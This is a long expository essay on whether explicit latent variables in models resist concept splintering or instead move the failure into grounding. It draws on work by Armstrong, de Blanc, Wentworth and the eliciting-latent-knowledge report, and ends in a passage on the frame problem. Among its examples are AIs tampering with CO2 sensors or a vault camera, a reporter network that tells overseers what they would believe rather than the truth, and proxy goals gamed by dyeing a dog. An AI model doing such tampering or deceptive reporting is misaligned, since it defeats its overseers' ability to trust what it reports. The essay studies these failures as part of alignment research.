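# Whether explicit latent variables prevent concept splintering or move it into grounding

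## Latent variables, grounding and splintering

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is not observed directly and can only be inferred from what is observed, such as the disease behind a set of symptoms. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example from biology, in which a few hidden factors, possibly dependent on one another, drive the measured expression of many genes. In an explicit model, the modeller specifies each latent variable and how it depends on the others. Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs are the usual forms. A deep neural network also computes many quantities between its input and its output, but nobody chose or named them.

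Names matter in AI safety because people want to use them to state goals, but the concepts behind the names often splinter. A concept splinters when it was well defined in one model but has several reasonable, conflicting extensions in a refined model or a new environment. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this model splintering and uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, so the one that was easiest to check could serve as the definition. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it, so an AI police officer using the old definition would arrest them for killing their patients.

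Some researchers expect models with named latent variables to resist splintering better than deep networks do. Others reply that a variable's name stays fixed while its grounding fails. Grounding is the link between a variable and the feature of the world that people want it to track, and it is always relative to a set of environments.

### A hidden animal with two visible signs

An example model has three variables. Animal is hidden and is either cat or dog, with probability 0.5 each. Colour (black or white) and Shape (cat-like or dog-like) are visible, and both depend on Animal. In the training data, nearly all cats are black and nearly all dogs are white, so the modeller sets the probability that Colour matches Animal to 0.99. Shape also matches Animal with probability 0.99.

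As a Bayesian network, this is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from Animal to each of its two "children". Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete case is the product of the entries:

P(Animal, Colour, Shape) = P(Animal) × P(Colour | Animal) × P(Shape | Animal)

A black cat with a cat's shape has probability 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.49. A white cat with a cat's shape has probability 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.005. Leaving out an arrow between Colour and Shape assumes that, once the species is known, colour gives no further information about shape. Three two-valued variables with no structure need seven free probabilities, while this network needs five, and the difference grows quickly as variables are added.

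The last two factors in the product make up the observation model, the part of an explicit model that gives the probability of each observation given the values of the latent variables. Applying Bayes' rule to the model then gives the probability of cat given a colour and a shape.

A probabilistic program expresses the same thing as code that makes random choices:

```
animal = cat or dog, with probability 0.5 each
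colour = the usual colour for that animal with probability 0.99, else the other
shape  = the usual shape for that animal with probability 0.99, else the other
```

Each run produces one imaginary animal. An inference routine works out how probable each animal is among the runs that match the observed colour and shape. Programs can also contain loops and branches, so the number of variables may differ between runs, which helps if a photograph shows an unknown number of animals.

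*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) credits Bayesian networks with calibrated uncertainty, conditional independence and a calculus of intervention, meaning rules for working out what follows when someone sets a variable by hand (for example, by dyeing the cat). The weaknesses it lists are structure that people have to craft by hand, vocabularies local to each model, and an inability to learn from unstructured data. The last weakness is important here because a camera delivers pixels, which have to be turned into values for Colour and Shape. Today this is usually done by a concept extractor, a learned network that reads the values of named variables off raw input. An explicit model that works from photographs therefore tends to have a deep network at its input.

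### What makes a variable stand for something

Nothing in the graph makes the node labelled "Animal" refer to animals, and renaming it "Tuesday" would change none of the numbers. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), Stuart Armstrong proposed an empirical test for whether a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world. Within a set of environments E, X is a symbol for x if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well. Armstrong suggested measuring this by high mutual information between X and x (knowing one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other) or by low conditional entropy (little uncertainty about x remains once one knows X).

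In the Animal example, how well coat colour works as a symbol for "cat" depends on E. Before any observation, the uncertainty about species is exactly one bit. In the training environment, knowing the colour reduces this to about 0.08 bits, so colour is a good symbol for "cat" there. In a town where coat colour is unrelated to species, knowing the colour doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

Armstrong's own example was a neural network trained only on images of black cats and white dogs. Its output counts equally as a symbol for "cat" and for "black". The training environment can't settle which of the two it means, because that would require an image of a white cat or a black dog.

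The definition grew out of an old dispute between the computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher John Searle over whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. *Web of connotations: bleggs, rubes, thermostats and beliefs*, the prequel to the 2018 definition, opens with Searle's side. Armstrong argues that Searle's case has force because the thermostat's internal variable, the current in a wire from a thermometer, correlates poorly with temperature outside the usual environments. In a laboratory, the current follows the temperature, and so do the estimates of a careful human with instruments and of an idealised robot. In ordinary life, someone leaves the thermometer in the sun, and the current then follows the thermometer's own temperature. A human would move the thermometer into the shade. If someone swaps the wire, the current no longer tracks the temperature at all. Across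 ordinary environments, then, "current in the wire" describes what the variable tracks much better than "temperature in the room" does.

If the set of environments also includes a fairly unintelligent adversary who wants to falsify the reading, the thermostat fails badly, while the human mostly succeeds. A very clever adversary would probably defeat the human too. If the set includes all possible environments, even a superintelligent robot will fail in some sufficiently contrived one, because it is still a computable system.

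*Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019) replaces Armstrong's earlier temperature example with an intruder in a greenhouse, because humans are not very sensitive to temperature. A door alarm goes off when the door breaks a circuit, so it misses a burglar who uses the window, and a gust of wind can set it off. A heat camera does better until somebody sprays the lens. A human guard does better than the camera, and a rich and dedicated human does better still. But a burglar who sprays the camera and then walks in through the door sets off the door alarm while the camera misses him. Grounding therefore comes in degrees, and a variable with better grounding overall can still fail where a worse-grounded one works.

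One reader objected that taking variables as the basic unit assumes that someone has already bridged the gap between symbols and meaning, whereas a child handles cups long before it has a word for them. Another complained that Armstrong had assumed an ontology, the set of things and properties that a model can represent. The point about cups seems fair as criticism of a general theory of meaning. It matters less here, because an explicit model's variables are given by construction and the question is whether they still track what they used to. The complaint about ontology is more serious, because the test compares X with some x in the world and so needs x to have a definite value. Armstrong concedes that before saying an agent fails to understand x in some strange environment, one should check that x is unambiguously defined there. It may not be if x is "death" on an operating table, or "natural"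 almost anywhere.

### When the concept itself comes apart

Armstrong formalised splintering in 2020 and outlined the basic idea for a general audience in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The 2020 formalism defines a model as a triple M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as pressure or colour. E is the set of environments in which the model is roughly valid, which for Newtonian mechanics excludes speeds close to that of light. Q is a probability distribution used to predict some features from others. A Bayesian network fits this scheme easily, with its nodes as the features and the product of its conditional probability tables as Q.

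A second model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} refines the first if it covers at least the same environments and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Formally, there is a map q from part of E\* onto E, so each old environment corresponds to one or more new ones. Armstrong illustrates this with the ideal gas law, whose features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The van der Waals equation adds the volume taken up by a mole of the gas's own molecules, which differs between gases. The map q drops that number, so it sends a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions, which are two environments in the new model, to the same environment in the old one.

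Suppose next that someone has a reward function R on the old model. An extension of it (Armstrong's word is "refactoring") is a reward function R\* on the new model that gives the old answer wherever there was one:

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every new environment e\* that q maps to an old one

This condition does not constrain R\* elsewhere. The refinement splinters R if R has simple extensions that disagree with each other. It splinters a feature if it splinters the reward that is 1 when the feature has a given value and 0 when it does not.

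The standard toy case uses two kinds of object that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that do not glow in the dark and contain palladium. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that do glow and contain vanadium. Let the old model have only colour and texture as features, and let R count red objects. Now refine it by adding shape and glow. One can extend R by counting red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things, or by any weighted mixture

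αR(red) + βR(smooth) + γR(cube) + δR(dark), with α + β + γ + δ = 1

and on every rube and every blegg all of these agree. The model has twice as many features as before and nothing has splintered.

Adding a single red, dark, furred cube to a world of a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to splinter the reward. Counting red things adds one for the cube, counting smooth things adds nothing, and the mixture adds 1 − β. A slide in Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models* shows a harder case, a red, dark, furred egg containing vanadium. The mixture gives it α + δ, which can be anything from 0 to 1 if no weight is negative.

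The definition requires extensions to be "simple" because otherwise every concept would splinter as soon as anything new turned up. For example, "Count the red objects, except for that particular one over there" also agrees with R on all the old cases, even if the excluded object is a flawless rube. Armstrong rules out such extensions by allowing only "natural" ones, and acknowledges that neither naturalness nor the permitted amount of disagreement has an exact definition. Whether a concept has splintered therefore depends partly on a judgement about which extensions count as natural. In physics this judgement tends to be easy. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that the Newtonian concepts of energy and inertial mass each had more or less one successor after relativity, whereas "temperature" had two, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the sensation of feeling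 hot.

A model with a fixed list of variables can hide an ambiguity in what its users originally meant. Suppose every red thing in the training environment is a cube and every blue thing is an egg, while in the wider world colour and shape are independent. A model with only a colour variable can move into the wider world without any sign of trouble, because "count red things" carries over in one way. Adding shape afterwards causes no trouble either, because by then the reward is plainly about red. But going straight from the training environment to the full model leaves two natural readings of the reward, red things and cubes, which conflict. Armstrong concludes that one should always check for splintering against the model of the training environment and never only against the last version.

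### New inputs and new features

Armstrong linked splintering to what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was built or trained and those in which it is used. A commenter on the 2020 account thought the link was weak. If a classifier trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat, the input is out of distribution, but the classifier still has the same features and the same Q, and nobody has refined anything. The commenter suggested using "out of distribution" for something that happens to a system and "splintering" for something a system does to itself when its features change, or accepting that splintering has two causes.

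Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The answer was that one prevents problems from strange inputs by improving the environment or the detection of strangeness, and problems from a system's own updates by changing the learning system so that dangerous updates become less likely. In the 2022 interview, Armstrong still preferred a single continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change of ontology.

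The commenter also pointed out that in most machine-learning systems, including deep networks, the list of features never changes and all learning happens in the parameters of Q. Features more naturally change in systems that build a causal graph as they learn. On that reading, explicit models that can add new nodes are more exposed than an ordinary deep network to splintering caused by their own learning, which is the opposite of what their advocates usually have in mind.

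The same commenter recommended defining the reward only over symbols for sensor readings and motor commands, and making sure that every refinement keeps those symbols. This does stop the reward from splintering in the formal sense, but it doesn't ensure that the readings track what they are meant to measure. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI with the goal of lowering atmospheric CO2, as measured by a network of sensors, which can succeed by tampering with the sensors. The symbol "sensor reading" then keeps its meaning even though the readings no longer reflect the state of the atmosphere.

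### Three kinds of failure

Franklin and colleagues discuss the redefinition of death, the falsified sensors and various misbehaving classifiers under one heading. It helps to distinguish three failures when judging explicit models.

Lumping occurs when one value of a variable covers cases whose differences now matter. "The heart has stopped" lumps a corpse with a transplant patient. In the Animal model, "cat" covers house cats and wildcats, which does no harm until a shelter uses the model to decide which animals to send home with families. Every number in the tables may still be correct, but the shelter has not decided how the old concept applies to the new cases, and more photographs will not settle that question.

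A link is broken when the variable's connection with its observations has changed or was never the intended one. If the Animal model is used in a town full of white cats, the 0.99 in its colour table is false, though the concept of a cat is still sound. A link that was wrong from the start is harder to spot. Franklin and colleagues mention a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that seemed to work until researchers found it was detecting chest drains, which are the treatment. When a concept extractor feeds an explicit model, the equivalent is a reasoning shortcut, which assigns the wrong meanings to the named concepts but still gives the right answers on the training task. Whether data could ever rule out such an assignment depends on identifiability. A latent variable is identifiable if the observable data, with stated assumptions, determine it up to harmless relabelling.

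A missing variable is a relevant quantity for which the model has no node. Suppose that poor light in the shelter both darkens coats and blurs outlines, so that Colour and Shape tend to go wrong together. The network has no node for light and no arrow between the two signs, so no choice of numbers in its tables can match the way animals and their signs now vary, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Armstrong remarks that it is always possible to redescribe such an episode afterwards as ordinary Bayesian updating in a richer model, but misleading, because the hard part was finding the missing feature. In the extreme case, the whole ontology has to be replaced, and an agent whose goals were stated in the old one is in an ontological crisis.

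One event can fall under two of these categories. The white cats are an example of a broken link, but someone who adds a variable for the town will describe them as an example of a missing variable, and both descriptions are accurate.

### The two positions

The argument for explicit variables is that people can inspect and change them one at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI, argues that a preference for compact theories with strong predictions will favour sparse causal models with abstractions that people can understand, much as in human science. If such a model goes wrong in a new town, somebody can find and correct the colour table without changing the shape table. If "cat" turns out to be too coarse, they can split its node. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that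 requires the AI to put its reasoning about latent variables into natural-language statements, and penalises it when the probabilities of those statements are inconsistent. The paper claims only that this partly mitigates the problem of getting a model's outputs to reflect what it internally believes.

The opposing argument starts from Franklin and colleagues' claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. If so, the node called Animal is a label on such a collection, and making the label explicit does not keep the features correlated. The distinction between explicit and deep models is also not very sharp. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* notes that the mapping from latent factors to observations can itself be a deep network with far more hidden units than there are factors, and that many deep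 generative models, such as autoencoders and diffusion models, already have an explicit latent layer. An AI and a human may also use different variables. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two Bayesian agents that model the same environment with different latent variables, and proves that translation between those variables is possible under certain conditions. An AI's variables would have to meet similar conditions before we could rely on human names for them.

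Advocates of explicit latent variables can accept all these points and still argue that a broken link is easier to find and fix when it is in a specific place in the model. Critics may agree that it is but doubt that anyone will check it, since a table with an incorrect 0.99 produces answers just as readily as a correct one.

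## Arguments about agents whose model of the world is replaced

People can correct a wrong table only while the model that contains it is still in use. An agent that learns may discard the whole model, including the variables its goal refers to. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmer can write the goal as a function of their movements. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them, which would leave the function without inputs.

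Everything in this example is explicit, and the programmer can assign a utility to each state of the world only because the programmer understands the ontology. De Blanc concedes that an agent with a fixed ontology would avoid the crisis, but argues that it would not be very powerful. A goal defined only over the agent's percepts would also survive a change of ontology, but de Blanc rejects it as a proxy for what the builders care about.

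### Translating a goal into the new model

De Blanc's proposed repair applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and that state produces an observation. For each action, a matrix T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The observation model is a matrix A that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

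Suppose the programmer has given every state of the old model a utility, and the agent now prefers a new model with different states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way. A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old matrix for that action, and translate the result back with ψ. This should match the new model's own matrix, and the reverse procedure should match the old one:

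ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀, for every action

The models should also agree about observations:

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A search then looks for the φ and ψ with the lowest total. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ links to it:

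U₁(new state) = the sum, over all old states, of φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state)

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values. The runs ended in several local optima, and the best one gave this map:

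| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Applying the old utility function through the map gives the fifth square a utility of 1 and all the others 0, so the agent goes to the right end. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, though one could also argue for the fourth square because the corridor is longer than expected.

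The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see it in both models. Suppose the goal had instead been the third of the four squares, which was one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the longer corridor, the fourth square is one step from the right end and the third is two steps from the left. The map gives the fourth a utility of 1 and the third 0.496, so the agent goes to the fourth, although nothing in the original goal favours it over the third. The goal has splintered in Armstrong's sense, and a procedure designed to match predictions has picked one of the extensions.

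De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It adds up the divergences with equal weights, a choice the paper doesn't justify, and different local optima can give different translations of the same goal. It also takes too much computation for large ontologies and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. The translation also loses some information. Translating the middle square of the new corridor into the old model and back returns the same square with a probability of only about 0.28.

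One critic of the paper imagined a robot that wants to reach the far end of a line and now distinguishes a hundred positions instead of ten. If the map simply drops the last digit, positions 30 to 39 all have the same utility, and a robot at 30 has no reason to walk to 39. Another reader replied that φ is probabilistic and can smooth out the steps. It can, but the two models' dynamics do not show whether the robot's designers would want a smooth goal.

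A more serious limitation is that the method compares only transitions and observations. Suppose the old model has a state "diamond present" and the new one distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect fake. If the two look alike and respond the same way to every action, the method cannot tell them apart and will probably give the fake the same utility as the diamond.

### An agent that cannot leave its first model

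Later in 2011, Armstrong considered what might happen if a repair like de Blanc's failed. He thought the most dangerous outcome was a goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would have trouble noticing the change. A commenter objected that the kind of agent Armstrong had in mind would never abandon its ontology. Its utility function uses the same ontology as its prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Bayesian updating only moves probability between hypotheses that the prior already contains. When the world stops fitting that ontology, the agent therefore either becomes more and more confused or, if the prior is expressive enough, models its observations in the old terms. In both cases the utility function still applies unchanged, but if people wrote it, it may no longer correspond to reality as they intended.

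Both outcomes occur if someone shows foxes to the Animal network, which has no value for "fox". An arctic fox is white and shaped roughly like a dog, so the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9999. A silver fox has much the same shape but a black coat. Its shape and color conflict, so the network gives cat and dog 0.5 each, however many silver foxes it has seen. A goal such as "house as many dogs as possible" remains well defined, and arctic foxes count as dogs under it.

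With a richer prior, an agent that can believe only in Newtonian atoms might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a huge Newtonian computer simulates them and sends the results to the agent's sensors. Its goal about the temperature of atoms could then refer to the atoms in that imaginary computer.

The comment is an early statement of the view that explicit variables move the failure into grounding. The agent keeps the variable, its name and the goal that uses it, but the variable no longer corresponds to what it was meant to represent in the world. This is in one respect worse than the crisis de Blanc described, because a programmer could test for an undefined goal, whereas the commenter's agent always has a number to maximise.

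For practical use, de Blanc suggests a design close to the commenter's, in which the agent has a probability distribution over many ontologies from the start. The programmer writes the utility function for one of them, and an automatic procedure translates it into all the others before anyone turns the agent on. Like the commenter's agent, this one always has a goal, but its translations may be wrong. A Bayesian network with a fixed list of nodes behaves like the commenter's agent, and a system that replaces its nodes as it learns behaves like de Blanc's original one.

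### Mass before and after relativity

Physics offers a real case on which to test both arguments. Newtonian mass is about as explicit as a variable can be, with a symbol, a unit and exact equations that connect it to force and momentum. In Newton's theory, momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass does not depend on its speed. In relativity no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass does not depend on speed, while relativistic mass is the quantity that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity. The formula that connects them, with v for speed and c for the speed of light, is

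relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

An object's rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵ at 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed. At 0.6 of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 25% larger than its rest mass. An agent with the goal of increasing the mass of the gas in a tank could pump in more gas under either definition. If "mass" means the sum of the molecules' relativistic masses, the agent could also heat the gas.

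De Blanc's method does not determine which reading is right. For slow bodies, both readings translate the Newtonian model almost perfectly. Once fast bodies are included, each reading preserves one Newtonian law and breaks another, so the choice depends on how much weight each law has in the total.

An agent that can't stop believing in a single Newtonian mass has a different problem, because its measurements of that mass can disagree. Suppose it studies a charged particle moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. It gets 1.25 times the rest mass if it calculates the mass from how sharply a magnetic field bends the particle's path, but about 1.95 times if it uses the acceleration produced by a force along the direction of travel. It can treat the disagreement as noise or suppose that there are extra forces. Either way, "more mass" is still a definite goal in its model, as the commenter predicted.

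Hartry Field used this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that "mass", as Newtonians used it, did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both. If so, asking which one Newton meant will not help an agent choose between them. Armstrong's remark that inertial mass had more or less one successor therefore seems hasty. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defends relativistic mass by defining mass as resistance to acceleration, which increases with speed, but it also keeps rest mass.

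Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend drew the more radical conclusion from such cases that when a theory changes, its terms come to refer to different things, even if the words stay the same. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that this depends on how many possible referents lie close together. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. In the same way, two theories can disagree about some properties of a thing and still refer to it, provided nothing else nearby fits better. Norton argues that Newton and Einstein refer to the same property by "mass" because they assign the same mass to the moon, up to tiny errors.

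Norton's argument works well for temperature, where thermodynamics and statistical physics agree on a single parameter that determines whether two bodies are in equilibrium. It works less well for mass, because relativity has two nearby candidates. But it does show that de Blanc's method, which matches the two models' dynamics, will find a goal's successor if there is only one plausible candidate and will choose arbitrarily if there are several.

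Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a description of a theoretical term can remain exactly true when the theory changes if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. Armstrong similarly tends to define grounding relative to a set of environments. Hao's approach would preserve the use of "mass" in experiments with slow bodies, but would not show an agent how to apply the term to fast ones.

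### Concepts with open texture

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have gaps of this kind, which he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether it applies. One of Waismann's examples was a cat that later grew to a gigantic size, or that could be revived from death. Nothing in how English speakers have used the word "cat" determines whether this animal would be a strange cat or a new species.

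Open texture differs from vagueness, which people can reduce with a more exact rule. Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Such a rule doesn't help with open texture because nobody knows in advance where the next gap will be. The word "mother" was precise enough until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up.

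Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds, such as gold. On this view, people use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, and science will eventually settle the doubtful cases. Waismann himself used gold as an example, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject the metaphysics behind the exception, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones, and that what counts as a natural division varies between sciences. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, raises a different objection, that Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. A case may be unsettled because the word's meaning does not determine whether it applies, or because nobody has yet found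 out whether it does. An agent should investigate further if the answer is only unknown, but it needs somebody to make a decision if the meaning leaves the case open.

Shapiro and Roberts list several ways for a community to deal with an unexpected case. The community can simply decide the case, let the word have more than one meaning, or invent new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". An explicit model makes it easy to invent new terms, since someone can replace the node "Mother" with two nodes. But a goal that referred to the old node then has to refer to one of the new ones, or to some combination, and the split doesn't determine which.

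### Goals that refer to another agent's variables

In de Blanc's paper, a single agent changes its own model. John Wentworth's "pointers problem" (2020) concerns a person whose goals an AI is supposed to serve, where the person and the AI have different models. Wentworth represents the person as an ideal Bayesian agent with a causal network of variables X, who picks the action that maximises

E[u(X) | do(action)]

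The expected utility of a person's action depends on their utility function u, and nearly all the inputs to u are latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the true values of those variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, even if they never find out. The problem is to say which features of the world, or which variables in the AI's model, correspond to the variables in the person's head, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes there may be no answer, as when the person wants ghosts to be happy.

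Watching what the person does cannot solve the problem. For any utility function u over latent variables, one can define another that uses only observations and actions:

u′(observations, action) = E[u(X) | observations, do(action)]

Averaging u′ over the possible observations gives the same expected utility as before for every action, so the two functions produce identical choices. For a shelter worker who uses the Animal model and wants to house cats, u is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, while u′ is 0.9999 for a black animal with a cat's shape, 0.5 for a black one with a dog's shape and 0.0001 for a white one with a dog's shape. The worker's choices can't show which function is the real one. The functions lead to different choices when an AI that knows about hair dye takes over, because dyeing a white dog black raises its value under u′ from 0.0001 to 0.5.

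Wentworth concludes that if the AI reasons with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses its own model, the inputs to u may not be defined. One of the solutions readers proposed would keep the person's model permanently as a coarse outline and allow the AI to consider only hypotheses that refine it, each with its own map back to the outline. The utility function would then apply to every hypothesis. This combines de Blanc's maps with the commenter's fixed ontology, but somebody still has to choose the maps, and there would be at least two possible maps for mass.

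Another reader expected a capable AI to understand what people mean by their words, so that people could just describe the variables in English. Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, people need to be able to pick it out to train the AI on it. He does think that many everyday concepts have real counterparts. He gives the example of trees, a repeated pattern that any good predictor would have reason to notice. His later work on natural latents tries to make this idea precise.

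### Two networks and a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops a similar problem into a concrete test case. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans lead to a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not predict the video. The aim is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the information in the predictor.

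The test case assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayesian networks, but with different nodes. The human might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a node for every point in space that records what is there. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce:

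- The direct translator computes each human node from the predictor's nodes. It searches the points in space for the diamond and then works out which of the human's options covers that place.
- The human simulator passes on only the video and the actions, and then works out what a human who saw them would believe.

The humans can provide reliable training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations the two reporters give the same answers, so they fit the training data equally well. If the humans make occasional mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistakes. The two reporters give different answers once the AI finds a way of tampering that no human could detect.

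This argument is evidence against the idea that explicit variables are enough, because both of its networks are fully explicit. The human's node for the diamond keeps its name and place in the human's network, but with the human simulator it tracks how things look on camera instead of where the diamond is.

Another argument partly supports the advocates of explicit models. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If the predictor's network is fairly small, the direct translator may well be simpler, and the penalty would select it. As the predictor grows, for example by reasoning about atoms or fields, the definitions become longer while the human simulator stays the same size. Eventually the penalty would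 select the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. A compact model with variables close to human ones should therefore be easier to translate, though this advantage may disappear as the model becomes more capable.

The humans could also try to adopt the predictor's network. But the best network for prediction may have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", in which case the humans would not know how to use it to answer questions about either. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the correspondence between two such networks ontology identification, and the Scientist AI proposal includes a reply to their argument. Christiano and colleagues were looking for training methods that work in the worst case, so a possible failure counted against a method even if it was unlikely. They doubted that AIs would differ from humans in the neat way that string theory differs from ordinary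 physics, and worried more about messy differences that are hard to describe. They were also very unsure how much of the overall difficulty ontology identification accounts for, and mentioned both 50% and 5%.

### How much the labels contribute

Wentworth's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* applies the same reasoning to explicit models. It discusses a textbook network in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. Wentworth argues that the network looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels, which affect the mathematics no more than renaming "Animal" would. On this view, checking that a node called "tree" robustly represents trees is as hard as checking what a neuron represents. He adds that unlabelled neurons at least make our ignorance obvious.

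A label therefore gives no protection against splintering and may delay its discovery. But several readers thought that explicit models had advantages that don't depend on labels. One of them distinguished systems whose parts people have optimised to do a stated job from systems trained end to end, where only the final output matters. Someone who knows what a part is for can test it separately in a new environment, even if the system's overall output still looks right. The reader expected this to let people build larger systems before something went badly wrong, though possibly with much worse performance. Wentworth agreed that it makes a difference of degree, but maintained that both kinds of system share the central problem of connecting the inside of a model to the world. This seems right to me about lumping, because the description of a part's job also uses words with open texture.

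The number of parameters matters too. One reader pointed out that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a deep network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that nobody can understand either if the program has a trillion and the network a quadrillion. When conditions change, someone has to recheck the link between each variable and the world, which is manageable for five variables but hopeless for a trillion.

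A third advantage is that a Bayesian network produces its answers with a known inference algorithm, which limits the kinds of computation that can take place. If researchers discovered that a deep network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some large hidden network, they would consider this a major advance in understanding the system, even with every node still unlabelled. Explicit models provide that knowledge without the research. Wentworth partly accepted this argument. The known algorithm matters for splintering because an error in the colour table can spread only along known paths.

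The most detailed defence came from a researcher in probabilistic programming, who argued that in practice people design the space of programs a learner can search so that every program in it has parts people can understand. Models that learn to generate handwritten characters work this way. Large hand-built models, such as game engines and epidemic simulators, show that people can understand each part of a model even when the whole is too complex for any one person. The reply was that a model of the whole world, including etiquette and the tricks mathematicians use, might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwriting, and that its parts might no longer have recognisable meanings.

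Designing the space of programs prevents a learner from discarding the concepts its designers chose, but it also makes the learner the kind of agent that the commenter described in 2011. If every program in the space builds characters out of pen strokes, the learner will describe even a letter made of printed dots as a set of strokes.

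## The frame problem and symbol grounding in classical AI

The designers of classical AI systems also chose every concept in advance. They wrote a program's knowledge as sentences in a formal logic or as if–then rules, so its symbols were as explicit as the nodes of a Bayesian network. The difficulties of these systems are therefore evidence about what explicit variables can and can't do.

### What an action leaves unchanged

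McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to prove in logic that one person could reach another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. Their axioms did not guarantee that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number, so they had to add this as an assumption. They called the general difficulty the frame problem.

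The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example with two rules. After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c, and after Move(x, p), it is at position p. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms" stating that moving an object preserves its colour and that painting it preserves its position.

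Each pair of an action and a changeable fact (a "fluent", in McCarthy and Hayes's terminology) may need its own statement. With 10 actions and 20 fluents, there are 200 pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 20 pairs are real effects and the other 180 need frame axioms, which state that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate about twice as many frame axioms as pairs, or 400 here, which allows for one axiom about a fluent staying true and another about it staying false. One of their examples is that an object keeps its colour when Canada elects a new prime minister.

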